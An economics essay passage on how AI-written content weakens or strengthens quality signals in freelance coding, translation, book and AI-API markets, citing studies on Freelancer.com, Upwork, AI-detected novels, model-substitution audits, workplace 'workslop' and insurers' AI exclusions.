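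### What makes a signal work

A seller can signal quality by doing something that low-quality sellers would not find worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973, using education as the example, that the signal must take more money or effort for low-quality sellers than for high-quality ones.

Suppose that a proposal tailored to a hotel's payment page raises a developer's expected profit by 100. A good developer can write one in an hour, which is worth 50 to her. A poor developer needs four hours, worth 200 to him, to work out what the hotel needs, so he doesn't write one. The hotel can therefore treat a tailored proposal as a sign of a good developer. If AI lets both produce one at a cost of 1, both will, and the hotel can no longer use proposals to tell them apart. Raising the cost to 50 for both wouldn't help, because both would still profit from sending one.

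In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an AI model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how well they fit the job, and estimated from click records how long each worker spent on the application.

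Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote ones that fit the job better and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers had good reason to reward such proposals. Raising the fit score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase was worth a $15 price cut, and the score no longer predicted how well the job would go. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool had an average score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower.

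To estimate who loses work, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The most able workers with the highest costs had the largest drop, 24%. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for less able workers.

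This resembles Akerlof's prediction, but it comes from a simulation, not a record of whom employers hired. The result depends on able workers having somewhat higher costs, because employers choosing on price would have hired them anyway if they had been the cheapest. The simulation also leaves out any help that AI gives with the coding itself. In the real data, the job completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99% of its earlier level, though a client may accept a program as complete without noticing a security hole.

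In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com responded to AI-written cover letters by giving more weight to past work on the platform. They found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages changed over six months. But work history may not replace the information that cover letters used to provide. In Galdin and Silbert's model, characteristics that employers can see, such as reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

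### When AI makes a signal more informative

AI can also make good and poor sellers easier to tell apart if it helps the good ones more. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright tested this in 2023 by having 343 people write job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert.

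Access to ChatGPT improved the pitches but made them more alike, and it increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on most measures. Evaluators were also willing to pay about $2 more for a background check or market research, up from about $37.

Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', and evaluators' squared errors fell by about 16%. For writers from English-speaking countries, these errors rose by about 18%. A second measure of accuracy showed no significant difference between the groups, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the difference in how much ChatGPT helped. ChatGPT may have helped experts in the first group more because those who struggle with general English still know the terms of their field and can use them to guide the AI.

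Whether a hotel can learn anything from an AI-assisted proposal depends on what the AI cannot supply. If a good developer uses AI to explain a risk specific to the hotel's old booking system, and a poor one gets only general advice, the proposals may be more informative than those written without AI. Newer models could narrow that gap by finding the risk for both developers. The evaluators in the experiment knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, while a hotel often has to guess whether a developer used AI.

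### Lower prices and cheaper production

If payment pages get cheaper, the cause could be hidden quality, cheaper production or both. To separate the two, researchers could have experts audit pages sold at different prices. They could also test whether prices fall more for jobs whose quality clients cannot check than for jobs whose quality they can, as should happen if hidden quality is lowering prices.

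Studies of freelance platforms have mostly measured contracts and earnings instead. An article by Brookings, a US research institute, reports that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI tools appeared in 2022. Earnings per contract therefore fell by about 3%, which could mean lower prices or smaller jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings fell without significant changes in price. They seem to have lost work more than bargaining power, as one would expect if clients started translating with AI themselves.

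Coding does not show a general collapse either. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that, after ChatGPT's release, the amount of work and earnings fell in translation but rose in web development. Clients who had lost confidence in web developers would probably have bought less from them.

The best evidence on how clients choose comes from Upwork, another freelance platform. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. They used each worker's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the worker would win. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work, such as translation, relative to unexposed work. The contribution of hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

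Much of the 7.8% follows from the method, because the four contributions have to account for the 7% fall in demand for exposed work. The growing importance of price is not a result of the method. In the last year of the data, demand within exposed work also shifted from more expensive workers to cheaper ones.

Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI has made workers' output more similar, so clients see less reason to pay for experience. If so, buying the cheaper work is sensible. But clients might instead be ignoring credentials because credentials no longer predict who will deliver careful work. The data do not include the quality of the finished work, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

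Interviews support the cheaper-production explanation. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that when clients and workers have the same tools, prices come to be based on the shorter working time. Some clients also make unrealistic demands because they overestimate AI, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026). These clients may offer less money for that reason rather than because they suspect poor work.

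### Which sellers leave

The 2025 review describes a study in which the number of active freelancers in writing and translation fell, but demand fell even faster. The drop in demand alone could explain why freelancers left, whereas Akerlof's model predicts more specifically that careful workers leave first.

The evidence is mixed and indirect. The Brookings article reports larger losses among experienced freelancers who offered more expensive, higher-quality services. But *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes research in which skilled workers gained and novices lost in fields where AI complements human work, such as machine learning programming. Siddiq and Zhang could not see workers who had closed their accounts before March 2026, so they could not determine who left.

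To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure how carefully freelancers worked before AI and then see who stayed on the platform. This test would still miss a developer who stays and keeps her five-star rating but stops checking her code.

### A market where buyers can judge the product

Readers can judge a novel much better than a hotel owner can judge code, even if they don't know who or what wrote it. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI text. Books with AI text in more than a quarter of their passages made up 20% of the sample but only 10% of the top-selling 5%, and they earned 11.3% of revenue in their first three months.

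Readers therefore avoided many of these books, or at least preferred others. Yet authors who wrote without AI still earned less. Among books with no detected AI text, early revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, a group of fantasy, supernatural and horror books, where AI arrived last and spread least.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of new books rather than their quality. The comparison is observational, and genres differ in other ways, but crowding is a plausible explanation. Sellers' incomes can fall when many more products compete for the same customers, even if every customer gets what they expected. Lower earnings among freelancers are therefore weak evidence of a lemons problem.

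### Sellers who secretly switch models

Developers who buy access to an AI model can be uninformed buyers too, because the seller could secretly answer their requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this, including running a compressed version of the model or switching models for a random share of requests. A seller could also recognize an auditor's test questions and use the advertised model only for those.

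It is difficult to detect when a seller substitutes a cheaper model, because honest sellers run the same model with different settings, which changes its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that looks for individual answers the advertised model would be unlikely to give under any normal setting. The researchers tried it on 26 honest endpoints (the connections through which sellers provide a model) and on mixtures that included answers from cheaper models. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings.

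That would make long-term cheating risky, but one failed test is poor proof of cheating. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers switch models for 10% of requests. At those rates, the test would flag about 35 of those 50 and up to 66 of the 950 honest sellers, so as many as two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong. Repeating the test would help if the false alarms are mostly due to chance.

Such limited cheating also saves the seller little. If the substitute costs a third as much to run, using it for 10% of requests cuts running costs by less than 7%. The researchers created the mixtures themselves, so these results show what a buyer could detect, not how often sellers cheat.

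### Poor AI work between colleagues

Reputation should work better inside a firm than between strangers, because colleagues know who sent them a piece of work and will deal with that person again. In September 2025, BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. Forty percent said they had received some in the previous month.

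According to BetterUp's summary of the results, 54% of recipients saw the sender of poor AI-produced work as less creative, 50% as less capable and 42% as less trustworthy. Yet 53% of employees admitted to sending such work at least sometimes. Either the loss of respect is not enough to stop them, or they do not expect colleagues to notice.

BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, based on the nearly two hours employees spend on each incident. But a BetterUp scientist told AB magazine that they would have spent only about 20 minutes less if the sender had not used AI. By that comparison, AI accounts for roughly $32 of the $186.

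All these figures are employees' own estimates, and BetterUp benefits if employers worry about how their staff work together. The survey covers only poor work that recipients noticed. A flawed report that everyone believed would not count as workslop, and its author's reputation might improve. Recipients may also blame AI for bad work that a colleague wrote unaided.

### Guarantees and insurance

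A guarantee can still satisfy Spence's condition when AI has made good writing easy to produce. Suppose a developer promises to pay a hotel 5,000 if an intruder exploits a flaw in its payment page within two years. If intruders exploit flaws in 1% of careful pages and 8% of unchecked ones, the promise costs a careful developer 50 on average and a careless one 400. If hotels pay 200 more for a page with a guarantee, only careful developers will offer it. But if hotels trace only a quarter of break-ins to the developer, the average costs fall to 12.50 and 100. Both kinds of developer then offer the guarantee, so hotels can no longer use it to tell them apart.

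An insurer can credibly promise to pay 5,000 when a freelancer without savings cannot. It also has a reason to find out who works carefully, and the means to do it. Suppose that careful developers have a 1% chance each year of causing a claim of 50,000, and careless ones a 4% chance. Most hotels will never have a claim involving either kind, but an insurer covering 1,000 of each would expect about 10 claims a year from the careful developers and 40 from the careless ones.

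If the insurer cannot tell the groups apart, it has to charge everyone at least 1,250 a year, and careful developers may drop their cover because their own expected losses are only 500. A competitor that inspects how developers check their code could offer the careful ones a policy for 600 and win their business. Hotels could then ask to see a developer's premium instead of trying to judge the code.

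In the United States, many insurers are instead seeking permission to exclude AI losses. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language, published six exclusion forms in July 2025, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Insurers' filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. Of 4,078 filing records, 3,955 involved types of cover that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) in July had seen insurers increasingly file to use the exclusions.

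The broadest of these forms excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Its definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system that can create content, including code. The definition doesn't consider whether anyone checked the work. A developer who reviews every line of AI code could therefore lose the same cover as one who reviews none, and both may have a reason not to disclose that they use AI.

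Some AI errors are still insured despite the exclusions. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the standard exclusion is optional and that cyber or professional liability policies may still cover some AI losses. Fenwick, another law firm, says insurers sometimes explicitly cover AI but more often exclude it. Filings do not show how many customers have bought policies with the exclusion, or what insurers charge for AI cover.

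This part of the market is not yet moving toward the guarantees that Akerlof's theory predicts. Insurers may think AI work is worse than human work, but they may also lack the claims data to price it, or fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Lower premiums for developers who prove they check AI code would be much better evidence that insurers can tell careful work from unchecked work.

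Even then, a premium would reflect only the losses that lead to claims. It could help a hotel owner choose a developer but would help a clinic much less in choosing an AI scribe, because patients may never discover what a note left out.
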